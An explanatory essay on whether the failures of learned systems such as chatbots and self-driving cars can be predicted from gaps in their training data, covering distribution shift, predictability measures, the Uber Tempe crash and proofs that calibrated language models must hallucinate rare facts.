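# Predicting the failures of learned systems from their training data, and what this means for trusting them in use

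## Learned systems, their training data and the argument for predictable failure

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting examples, not from rules written by hand. Familiar cases are chatbots and the software that recognises cyclists in a self-driving car's camera images. Developers collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. How the program handles an unusual input depends heavily on which examples it learned from. A common view is that such systems fail where examples were scarce. Some people go further and argue that engineers who know where examples were scarce also know where the system will fail, so everyone can trust it elsewhere.

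### Building a chatbot and a self-driving car

To build a chatbot, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text (web pages, books, computer code) to predict each next piece of text from the text before it. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any style but may not respond to a question by answering it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example conversations, reward the answers that people or other programs rate highly, and train it to refuse some requests. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known town engineer who died in 1931. If the model can produce the right date, it probably learned the date in pretraining, perhaps from a single web page. Whether it gives a confident date or declines to answer depends a good deal on post-training.

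A self-driving system has more parts. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in cars with no driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving, but its fully autonomous miles now far exceed them. Waymo also trains its driving model in a simulator, where the model is rewarded or penalized for its actions. Simulation can supply scenes that no car has recorded, such as the elephants and tornadoes described in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

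Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes other components alongside the learned driver, including detailed maps, which the car treats as one more input, and a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company calls that layer AI-based too, so the system doesn't divide clearly into learned and written parts. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said one reason not to leave everything to one network is that even the best models hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident falsehoods, and a car on the road can't discard a bad output and start over.

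Other designs separate the learned part from the written rules more clearly. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) applied explicit traffic-safety rules to the output of a trained driving network without changing the network. Task success on Fail2Drive, a test of rare driving situations, rose by 15%. With such a design, a car may have a rule for a situation even if its training data contains no examples of it.

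### Training data and the inputs met in use

The training set is the set of examples that developers used to train the system. The training distribution is the source they drew those examples from, such as the streets of a certain city over a certain year. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that the system receives in use.

A finite training set misses some of what its source produces. Suppose one kind of street scene turns up once in a million scenes, and developers record a million scenes at random. The chance that they record none of that kind is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. One such omission hardly matters, but streets have a long tail of many kinds of scene that are each rare but together common. If 10,000 kinds each occur once in a million scenes, they make up 1% of all scenes, and the recordings will lack about 3,700 of them. A car driving on the same streets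 would meet one of the missing kinds about once in every 270 scenes.

Each missing kind of input is a coverage gap, meaning that it occurs in use but was rare or absent in the training set. The little-known birthday is one example. A pedestrian who crosses in the middle of a block, away from any marked crossing, may be a subtler one. Recordings of city driving will include some such pedestrians, but *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) explains that expert drivers supply plenty of successful manoeuvres and few dangerous failures or recoveries. A network could therefore have seen many midblock pedestrians but almost no case of a driver noticing one too late.

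Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems concerning accidents. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives a standard example, in which a car trained on San Francisco's roads meets snow in Boston. Formally, if p is the training distribution and q is the deployment distribution over inputs x and correct outputs y, there is a shift whenever p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). This can happen even when the inputs look the same as before, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains. For example, the right answer to "How old is she?" changes every year, although the question and her birthday stay the same.

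Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training set. Learned systems would be useless without it, since nearly every camera image is new in its details. A network that has learned to brake for people at marked crossings may well brake for a person crossing midblock, who looks and moves in much the same way. But a system cannot infer a birthday that is missing from its training data, because other people's birthdays carry no information about it.

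Sorting inputs into kinds raises the question of who decides what counts as a kind. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to lists of odd situations that people find difficult. One earlier taxonomy treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have systems that drive the car only in traffic jams. They instead define a corner case as a new input whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so fog stops being one once foggy images are added to the training set. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every photograph, because no two match pixel for pixel. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate how densely training images cluster around a new image, for instance by measuring its distance to the nearest ones in the network's internal numerical representation. This is sensible,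 but whether a region counts as "thin" then depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

### The case for trust and the case against it

The argument that failures are predictable, and that prediction earns trust, has four steps:

1. Failures occur where training coverage is thin.
2. Engineers can identify the thin places before deployment.
3. Identifying them shows where the system will fail.
4. People can therefore trust the system elsewhere.

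Safety engineering for vehicles comes close to this in practice. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the standards ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 require developers to specify edge cases, the rare situations at the boundary of the conditions they designed the system for. Finding the dangerous ones lets engineers change the design or narrow those conditions. The search also serves as evidence that they have dealt with any gaps it found, but not with those it missed.

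Trusting a system on every input outside the thinly covered areas that engineers have identified is strictly justified only if all its failures fall inside those areas. The claim that failures occur where coverage is thin is not enough to show this. Someone must also show that engineers have identified every thinly covered area, since a single overlooked one can undermine the conclusion. It matters less if the system would work on some inputs in the identified areas. People would then avoid using it there unnecessarily, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous.

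There is evidence that learned systems tend to fail where their training data is sparse. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the computer scientist Philip Koopman on a crash involving an overturned double trailer. Koopman said that a system without many examples of such a thing "may have no idea what's going on". Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he had seen a similar failure on a small scale in 1998, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers. The networks handled some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data contained no examples with a 1 in the last place. Anyone who inspected the data could have identified that gap in advance.

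Finding where a modern system's training data is thin takes more work, but researchers can do it when they have both the training inputs and the test inputs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted a language model's safety-training prompts, and the prompts of three public tests, into categories of harm. The categories that each supplied under 5% of the training prompts together made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. This comparison required the test prompts, and before deployment nobody has the inputs that users will send.

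The same paper's results fit poorly with the idea that systems fail where their training data is sparse. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts, yet the paper's proposed training method reduced the rate of harmful responses in that category from 24.2% to 3.8%. Anthropic likewise reports that today's leading models generally behave well on unusual prompts they were not trained on. Systems also fail where training data is plentiful. Schmidt and colleagues have a separate category, "risky", for scenarios that were present in training and can still end in a collision. A child who runs out from behind a parked car is in danger however many recordings of such children exist, because the parked car hides the child from the moving car's sensors.

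Marcus starts from much the same premise as the four-step argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* appeared in August 2023, a week after California regulators let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand across San Francisco and just after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete. In it, Marcus argued that nobody can list all the strange things that happen on roads, and that something new turns up however much data developers add. In the notation above, T never fits inside K. He concluded that no driverless car had earned trust.

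His premise has held up better than his conclusion. Waymo now says that finding every edge case is impossible. It also reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles and, in its post of December 2025, a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers where it operates. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only the places where it has chosen to drive. Still, they point to a possibility that both arguments leave out, which is that a low measured rate of harm can support relying on a system before all its gaps are known. Both arguments require a complete list of gaps before a system can be trusted, and they differ on whether such a list is possible. When Waymo (2025) published its criteria for releasing a system, its chief safety officer described the question as what "safe enough" looks like, which is a question about rates of harm.

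### Plaut's argument from distribution shift

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (February 2026), Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, asks why a system that passed its training would do harm. He offers what he calls a simplified argument. The system hopefully did nothing bad in training, since otherwise nobody should have deployed it. If it does something bad in deployment, then some difference between the two environments is the likely cause.

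A word stronger than "likely" would be wrong, as a little arithmetic shows. Let f(x) be the chance that a fixed system fails on an input of kind x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of that kind of input in the training distribution and in use. The system's failure rate is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all kinds of input on the training distribution, and the sum of q(x)f(x) in use. These rates are equal if p and q are the same, so a lasting rise in the failure rate requires a shift. Even without a shift, a chatbot that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and answers a million questions a day will give about a thousand wrong answers a day. A shift can also lower the failure rate, if use moves towards inputs that the system handles well.

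Plaut grants most of this himself. He lists faults that testers missed because they were rare, and faults that developers found and accepted. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of staying hidden through 10,000 tests, and will then turn up about ten times in the next million uses. One of his own examples contains an accepted fault. In CoinRun, a simple video game that researchers use to study learning, an agent still missed the coin in roughly 5% of attempts by the end of training, before anyone changed the game. A program can also memorise its training set and do worse on fresh examples from the same source, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence unless developers have also tested the program on examples they held back.

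Plaut also thinks that engineers could not solve the problem by listing the gaps in the training data. He imagines a coffee-making robot that was trained only on uncluttered counters and then encounters a vase. The robot cannot tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the data, but they could not add everything, and new situations keep arising after training ends. He proposes a system that recognises unfamiliar situations and asks for help.

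A shift that explains a failure afterwards may have been impossible to foresee. Every input on which a system fails differs in some respect from every input in its training set, so an investigator who looks for a difference will always find one. The overturned trailer is a convincing explanation in hindsight, but it is much less clear that anyone would have listed it the week before, among thousands of other objects in odd positions. Rudner and Toner similarly argue that a shift engineers anticipate is relatively straightforward to manage, but that in most cases they cannot know in advance which unexpected situations a system will meet.

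Plaut's own example of the pedestrian was a foreseeable failure, and it fits his argument less neatly than he suggests. On 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched its classification of her several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement at each switch. A shortage of training examples may have contributed to the changing classifications. But discarding the record was a design decision, as were the rule that pedestrians away from a crosswalk were not assigned the goal of crossing the road and the one-second suppression of braking after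 the software detected an emergency. The operator, who was supposed to step in, was streaming a television show on her phone.

By then, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Their operators had occasionally met people crossing midblock, and Uber's training prepared them for jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

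## What it means for a failure to be predictable

The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of people crossing midblock. Uber could have foreseen that its cars would meet such pedestrians and might handle them badly, even if it couldn't have predicted when a crash would happen. Calling a failure predictable therefore leaves a lot unspecified, including what someone could have predicted and what they would have needed to know.

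### Failure rate, location and kind

A forecast can be about how often a system fails (the failure rate), which inputs it fails on (the location), or what it does when it fails (the kind of failure). For a chatbot that answers questions about the birthdays of little-known people, for example, a failure could be any reply that doesn't give the right date.

A tester who asks a chatbot 1,000 typical questions about people's birthdays and counts 200 failures can expect about 200 in the next 1,000. If she kept only the total, she can't tell which people the chatbot gets wrong, or whether it declined to answer or made up a date. An engineer might search the training set for 50 people and find none of their birthdays. He can predict that the chatbot will fail on all but a few lucky guesses, but he can't work out an overall failure rate without knowing how often users ask about those people and how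 the chatbot does on everyone else. A colleague may know only that post-training taught the chatbot never to decline. She can predict that its failures will be confident false dates, but not how many there will be or which people they will be about.

In the notation used earlier, f(x) describes where failures occur, and the failure rate in use is the sum of q(x)f(x) over x. Many different functions f give the same sum, so the rate alone is not enough to work out where failures occur.

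Test results often give only the failure rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails equally often at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. (An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks such as changing a flight booking.) They had agents based on 15 models attempt each task five times. For each task they took the share of successful attempts, p̂, and computed (2p̂ − 1)², then averaged over tasks. Two agents with the same failure rate can therefore score differently: one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Scores were low for all 15 models, even though the researchers had switched off random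 sampling wherever a model offered that setting, so knowing which task an agent faces is often not enough to predict whether it will succeed on a given attempt.

### Prediction beforehand and explanation afterwards

In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (journal version, January 2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care about whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which an explanation after the event does not settle.

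Anyone can score a forecast of failure afterwards against every case it covers, whereas someone explaining failures may look only at the cases that failed. Suppose engineers list 1,000 rare objects that are missing from a car's training data, and the car later meets all of them and crashes into five. An investigator will find all five on the list and may conclude that the gaps in the data explain the crashes. As a forecast of failure, though, the list was right only five times in 1,000, because the car passed the other 995 objects safely.

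A prediction made shortly before the harm can still count as "in advance". Some predictors assess the input before the system runs. Others assess the output before anyone acts on it, as a content filter does with a chatbot's reply. Waymo's onboard checking layer works similarly. Assessing the output is usually easier, but it requires running the system first.

Zhou and colleagues also require a predictor to predict only whether a system will succeed, not everything it will do. A passenger, for example, needs to know whether the car will arrive safely but doesn't need to know every turn of the steering wheel. Predicting success is often much easier than predicting behaviour, though there are exceptions. If a program sends every customer complaint to the same department, its behaviour is easy to predict, but predicting which complaints it misdirects requires knowing where each one belongs.

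### A definition of unpredictability

Zhou and colleagues measure unpredictability by how badly the best available predictor does:

Q(p, E, F_b) = the minimum, over all p̂ in F_b, of the expected value of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- i is an input, s a system and u a user. The outcome may depend on all three.
- E is the distribution from which inputs, systems and users come. For one fixed chatbot it amounts to the deployment distribution.
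- V is validity, a measure of how well things turn out. In the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and v is the value that actually occurs.
- p(V | i, s, u) is the true probability of each outcome for that input, system and user. (The letter p stood for the training distribution earlier and has no connection with it here.) The probability of success is 1 − f(x) in the earlier notation.
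- p̂ is a predictor, a rule that looks at i, s and u and states a probability for each outcome.
- F_b is a family of predictors, and b is the budget that limits them, such as computing time, data or the number of features they may use.
- S is a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an actual outcome into a penalty. Zhou and colleagues require a strictly proper rule, meaning that a predictor minimises its expected penalty only by stating the true probability. An example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of success and v.

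Q is the lowest average penalty of any predictor in the family. It is zero if some predictor within the budget predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty.

The simplest example is a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A predictor that always states 0.7 incurs a squared-error penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails. Its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any stated probability r, the expected penalty is (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. The first term measures the predictor's error, and better information can reduce it to zero. The remaining 0.21 comes from the coin, and no predictor can remove it if the coin is truly random. Statisticians call these two parts epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

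The failure rate of such a coin is nevertheless easy to predict. If a chatbot independently gives the right date 70% of the time, then in about 95% of batches of 1,000 answers, between 670 and 730 will be right. But nobody can predict whether the next answer will be right. For an event of probability p, the lowest possible Brier score is p(1 − p). The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues is closely related to this minimum, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task would therefore score only about 0.16 for consistency.

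### Six cars with the same success rate

A penalty of 0.21 can also arise because the predictor lacks information. If a system always succeeds on 70% of inputs and always fails on the rest, a predictor that cannot tell the two groups apart does no better than it would with the coin.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, which each complete 62.5% of their journeys. If every journey counts as either a success or a failure, a forecaster who knows only this rate gives each journey a 0.625 chance of success and has an expected Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234, for every car. The cars differ in how their failures depend on the windingness of the road and the thickness of the fog.

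Car A's success depends mainly on windingness, and car B's on fog. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts a number into a probability, can predict each car's results well from that one feature. For cars C and D, a predictor needs both features. No simple function of windingness and fog predicts the results of E and F well, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether these two cars' failures have any pattern. If the budget b is the number of features that a logistic function may use, then Q is low for A and B when b is 1. When b is 2, Q is also low for C and D but still high for E and F.

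The figure of 62.5% comes from *Not a Number*, a 2022 conference paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues. The paper describes one car that struggles on winding roads in heavy fog and another that crashes occasionally and seemingly at random. It also gives a real example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents searched a simulated arena for rewards. Two entrants, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates on the simple search tasks that the researchers examined. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, while Sparklemotion's results showed little pattern.

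Sparklemotion's failures did have some pattern, however. It did fairly well when the reward was on its left and badly when the reward was on its right. Burnell and colleagues had classed the reward's side as an irrelevant feature because it should make no difference to the task. Similarly, Car E may fail whenever the sun is low, and its failures may look random only because the chart doesn't include the sun's height.

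### The validity envelope

A predictor can also help people decide where to use a system. The validity envelope is the set of conditions under which people can predict that the system will work acceptably. Zhou and colleagues define it as the largest part of E in which the expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected penalty is at most σ. The user or developer chooses ω and σ.

The formula computes expected validity from the predictor's own probabilities, so the limit on the penalty is needed to exclude conditions where the predictor is overconfident. Suppose a predictor gives a car a 99% chance of success on mountain roads, where the true chance is 70%. With ω set at 0.95, the mountain roads meet the first requirement. But the predictor's expected penalty there is (0.99 − 0.7)² + 0.21, or about 0.29, so any reasonably strict σ excludes them.

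Taken literally, the definition can admit inputs on which the system is predicted to fail. If car A succeeds on every straight road and fails on every winding one, and the predictor predicts this correctly, the straight roads easily pass with ω at 0.99. But the definition requires the largest set that passes, so it also admits winding roads until they make up 1% of the total. Zhou and colleagues describe another rule that avoids this by accepting an input only if its own predicted chance of success reaches a threshold. That rule is better wherever a single failure can kill someone, provided that the predicted chances are accurate.

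Either way, the envelope depends on both the system and the predictor. Car E succeeds as often as car A, but a forecaster who knows only how winding the road is and how foggy it is may find no conditions in which E is predictably safe. If the height of the sun turns out to explain E's failures, a forecaster who also knows the sun's height can find an envelope for E, even though the car hasn't changed.

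### "Predictable in principle"

With unlimited computation, the failures of any deterministic system are predictable in principle. Such a system always gives the same output for the same input, so the predictor can run an exact copy and compare its output with the right answer. An earlier version of the same paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), puts unpredictability at exactly zero in this case. The journal version describes it only as approaching zero with enough data, time and other resources. Neither result depends on what the training data contained, so neither can support the idea that failures occur where the data has gaps.

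Listing failures before deployment poses a further problem, because the definition gives the predictor each input and nobody has the users' inputs that early. In theory, one could run a perfect predictor on every possible input, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words.

How predictable a system is also depends on what the predictor knows. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a chatbot may answer the same question differently even when its settings rule out random choices. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting small differences in rounding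 can change the reply. Someone who knew every request on the server could reproduce each reply exactly, but the variation looks random to a single user, who can't see the other requests.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes a model's output repeatable with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. The software can also repeat replies that involve random sampling, because the user can fix the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. Repeatable replies can still be wrong, but a test of such a system shows what it will do with the same input next time.

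### Four predictors

Whether a failure is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it, what information they have, and what resources they can use. For example, four people might each want to know whether the chatbot will get the town engineer's birthday wrong.

The first has only the training data. If the birthday appears nowhere in it, she can be nearly certain that the chatbot won't produce the right date. If it appears on a single page, she can't tell whether the model will have retained it. Prediction is even harder for inputs that the model might handle by generalising. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes results in poorly represented regions as unpredictable, however well the model generalises. That is too strong for predictors in general, but it fits her. She can see how few midblock pedestrians the recordings contain, but not whether the car will brake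 for one. A coverage gap therefore usually leaves her unsure, and only sometimes gives her reason to expect failure.

The second has the data and the training procedure. He could train the system again and see what happens, but this may take as much computation as the original training. If he also knows every random choice and repeats every calculation exactly, he gets the same model. He can answer some questions without retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how a model's output would change if developers added or removed certain training examples. It works backwards through the entire training run to calculate how much each example affects the model's error on one chosen test input. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which looks for ways to reduce the computation, reports that these predictions are nearly perfect but that each new test input requires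 another pass through the whole run. He could use such a method to predict how the answer about the town engineer would change if one web page were missing from the training data, but only if he had already thought to ask about the town engineer.

The third has the finished model and can ask it for the date. To know whether the answer is wrong, she needs the correct date, and if she already has that, she has little need for the chatbot. Repeating the question helps a little, because if she asks ten times and gets ten different dates, at least nine are wrong, but getting the same date every time shows only that the model is consistent.

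The fourth has the model's test record, which lists earlier questions and whether the model answered each correctly. He may know nothing about the training data or the model's internal workings. If the chatbot failed on 80 of 100 similar people, he can estimate its chance of success with the town engineer at about 20% without running it. Researchers have built automatic predictors that work this way, and they depend on how closely new questions resemble the tested ones. Outsiders often lack such a record. Burnell et al. (2023) complained that developers rarely publish results for individual test questions, and that averages are a poor guide to any particular situation.

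The fourth person can predict failures better than the second, although he knows far less about how the system was made, because his list contains judgements of which answers were right. The four-step argument for trust mostly concerns the first person, an engineer who knows where examples were scarce. The argument works only if she can predict failures well on her own or if tests of the finished system supplement what she knows. Even then she would have to pass her forecast on to users, who typically have none of the four kinds of information beyond their own experience with the chatbot.

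### Predictable systems that always fail

A chatbot that answers every question about a birthday with "30 February" is always wrong, and anyone who has noticed this can predict its failures perfectly. Q is zero for this chatbot, as it would be for one that was always right. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), based on a survey of expert opinion, accordingly separates predictability from reliability, which it defines as the extent to which a system does or does not fail.

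Zhou and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary program that sends complaints to one of five departments, though two of their figures seem mistaken. They define predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly says whether the program will choose the right department. They give 0.20 for a program that chooses at random, and 0.70 for one that always picks a department to which 15% of complaints belong. But a predictor that always says "wrong" would be correct in 80% of cases for the random program and 85% for the other, so both programs are easy to predict, mainly because they are so often wrong.

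For someone who knows only a system's success rate p, the lowest expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at a success rate of 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.0099 at 99%. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% therefore makes the system more reliable but, for this observer, much less predictable. How much a user gains from predicting failures depends on what else the user can do when the system is likely to fail, and on how often it succeeds the rest of the time.

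## Rare facts and how often a chatbot gets them wrong

An engineer can estimate from the training data alone how many questions will ask for a birthday that the data doesn't contain, even without a list of the people concerned. If the facts follow no pattern, she can use a theorem to convert this estimate into a minimum error rate for a base model. This is probably the strongest case for predicting a learned system's failures from its training data, though she can predict only the failure rate, not which questions the model will get wrong or what false answers it will give.

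### Estimating what is missing

Missing mass is the probability that the next example from a source is of a kind not yet seen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, which he credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate, which is the number of kinds that occur exactly once divided by the total number of examples.

Suppose someone reads ten mentions of people's birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about people who each come up once. The singleton rate is 3/10, so the reader estimates a 30% chance that the next mention will be about somebody new.

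This works because each of the ten mentions can be checked against the other nine. If she had held back one mention of Einstein and read the rest, he would not have been new to her, since three other mentions of him remained. If she had held back the only mention of somebody, that person would have been new. Three of the ten mentions would have been new to a reader of the other nine, so three in ten is a reasonable guess at how often an eleventh will be new to a reader of all ten. Ten mentions are far too few for an accurate estimate, but the error shrinks as the number of mentions grows.

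We can check the method against the earlier example of street scenes, where a car met a kind of scene missing from its million recordings about once in every 270 scenes. About 3,700 of the 10,000 rare kinds will occur exactly once in the recordings, so the singleton rate is also about one in 270, or 0.37%. The earlier calculation required knowing how many rare kinds there were and how rare each one was. Good-Turing needs only the recordings and a rule for deciding when two of them show the same kind of thing, though such a rule is much harder to write for street scenes than for birthdays.

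### Why a base model makes up birthdays

Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They imagined a base model trained only on true statements, and they considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman's tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model that has learned to add can get new ones right.

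The argument depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Roughly speaking, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability are on average about that common in the source of its training data. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the source are about people absent from the training set. A well-calibrated model will produce unseen birthday statements about 20% of the time. It has no information about which of them are true, and for each person there are 364 false dates and one true one, so almost all of that 20% will be false.

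Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate of such falsehoods is at least the singleton rate, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. Their proof dealt with a model that generates text without being asked anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions, and to training data in which the reply is sometimes "I don't know". Three of its four authors were then at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

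The newer proof relates answering questions to the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A language model can be used for this task by accepting every answer to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues test it on a mixture of half true answers and half randomly chosen false ones, and show that the model's own rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test. For a person missing from the training data, the true birthday looks like any other date, so the model does no better than chance on the test and errs half the time. It therefore gets practically every such birthday question wrong if it gives a date.

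A cleverer design wouldn't help, because no network, however large, can predict a random draw that hasn't happened yet. Nothing in the training process depends on the birthdays missing from the training data, so we can treat them in the proof as if they were drawn at random after training ended.

### Working out the minimum error rate

The result is Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper and Theorem 3 in the *Nature* version. With a probability of at least 99%,

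err ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the share of questions to which the base model gives a false answer. "I don't know" doesn't count as false.
- N is the number of training examples. Each one is a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".
- sr is the singleton rate, here the number of questions that the training set answers exactly once, divided by N.
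- W is the number of false answers available for a question. If questions differ, W is the smallest such number. For birthdays it is 364, leaving out 29 February.
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for luck in which examples the developers happened to collect. It shrinks as N grows.
- δ is the miscalibration. Take all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W. δ is the difference between how often the model produces such answers and how often they occur in the training source.

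Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2 and there are 100 million training examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015. The bound is then 0.180 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated base model would answer at least 18% of questions with a false date.

With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound falls far below zero and gives no information, since no error rate can be negative. Even with perfect calibration, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. This is mostly because the proof uses generous safety margins. The formula in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* puts the ordinary Good-Turing estimate within about 0.06 of the true missing mass at 10,000 examples and within 0.0006 at 100 million, again with 99% probability.

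Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated model that does about as well as the bound allows. It memorises every birthday in its training set. When a question is about anybody else, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. In the case with 100 million examples, it errs on at most 20.1% of questions. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve there is between 18% and 20.1%, a narrow range for a prediction that uses only counts.

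The model just described gets every singleton right, and all its errors concern people missing from its training data. Singletons matter because we can use their number to estimate how many people are missing. If the town engineer's birthday is on one web page in the training set, the theorem gives no reason to expect a wrong answer about him.

The theorem's singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of different facts. In the small count above, three of the five people came up once, which is 60% of the people but only 30% of the mentions, and the theorem uses the 30%. The usual summary, which appears in both papers, is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This can also mislead, because the 20% sounds like a share of the different facts.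 The figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, drawn with repetition, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The model then generated 10,000 records, and any that did not match a real record counted as a hallucination.

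As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But the singleton rate alone would have overpredicted hallucinations by a factor of about two at the top of the range. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the type and size of model and with the data, so they claim only that the two rates rise together.

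They then fine-tuned four transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's chatbots, though these four are old and very small by current standards. These models also hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once.

In another experiment, Miao and Kearns held the share of single-occurrence facts at about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each towards the end of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly. The repetition made the model overconfident about some true facts, so it produced them more often and produced material it had barely learned less often. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more when the repetition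 came at the end of training, but 8–10% less when it came at the start.

These experiments support the direction of the theorem but weaken the idea that counts of the training data determine the error rate, because two models can learn from the same facts and differ by 40% in how often they make things up. The check was not fully independent, since the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

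### Rare facts in real training data

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), looked at language models trained on ordinary web text. It counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

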